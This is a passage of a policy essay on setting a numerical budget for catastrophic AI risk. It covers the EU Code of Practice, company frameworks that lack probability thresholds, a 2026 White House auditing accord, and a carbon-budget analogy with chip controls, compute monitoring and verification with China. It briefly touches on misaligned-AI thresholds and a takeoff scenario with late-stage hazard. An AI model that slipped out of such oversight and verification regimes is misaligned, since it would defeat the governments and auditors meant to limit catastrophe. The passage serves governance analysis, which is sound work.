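The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a numerical risk estimate. Developers that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

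Developers' own frameworks mostly describe how severe an outcome would have to be, but not what probability of it is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they studied combined severity and probability in a single risk tolerance. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what probability of such an event would be too high. Google DeepMind set no criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned AI because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

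These gaps make the promises hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", it would be difficult to show that it had broken that promise.

The White House accord of September 2026 originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the six companies accepted in December:

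- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the original terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan notes that they don't specify when the auditors must finish. None of the deadlines concerns a level of risk. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own standards, but not whether it has exceeded a risk budget, because nobody has set one. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas the AI Futures Project wants the government to choose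 the assessors.

Governments can act forcefully without a budget, as the US did when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. But they lack an agreed measure that they could use to decide when to act, and that a company could use to judge in advance whether it was likely to face such action.

### Rivals outside the scheme

Suppose a group of countries wants to limit the world's total risk to 10%, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Assessors expect developers elsewhere to add 0.08, which leaves 0.025 for members. If those developers then speed up and the estimate rises to 0.12, the members' allowance falls below zero, and the world would exceed its limit even if all the members' developers shut down.

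Countries with a negative carbon budget can pay to remove CO2 from the air. AI developers can't remove the hazard from an outsider's models, but they may be able to reduce it by giving away safety methods. Sagan and colleagues similarly wanted the US to give Soviet engineers batteries that could survive sterilisation. The safety methods would need to make outsiders' models safer without making them more capable.

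Members could also slow outsiders by making their own models harder to steal or copy. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, and American companies that raced ahead with poor security might lose that lead to theft. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, as the US has done with China since 2022 for other reasons. This may encourage those countries to make their own chips.

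If China joined, each side would have to check the other. Inspectors can use whistleblowers and internal records to check a company, but they would have a much harder job with a government that wanted to hide something. The project thinks they would need equipment that engineers still have to develop, such as monitors on the cables between chips, and a way to limit "dark compute", meaning chips the agreement doesn't cover. The two governments would also have to agree on the auditors, which is harder than one government choosing them.

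A country could still leave when its allowance ran out, as Canada did. Canada's extra emissions added slightly to the same harm that all emissions cause. In Gan's scenario, however, most of the hazard comes at the end of the takeoff, so a country that left when its share was nearly gone might do so just before the most dangerous stage. It could also use the chips it had kept idle to start a sudden race, which the AI Futures Project wants to prevent through "mutually assured compute destruction".
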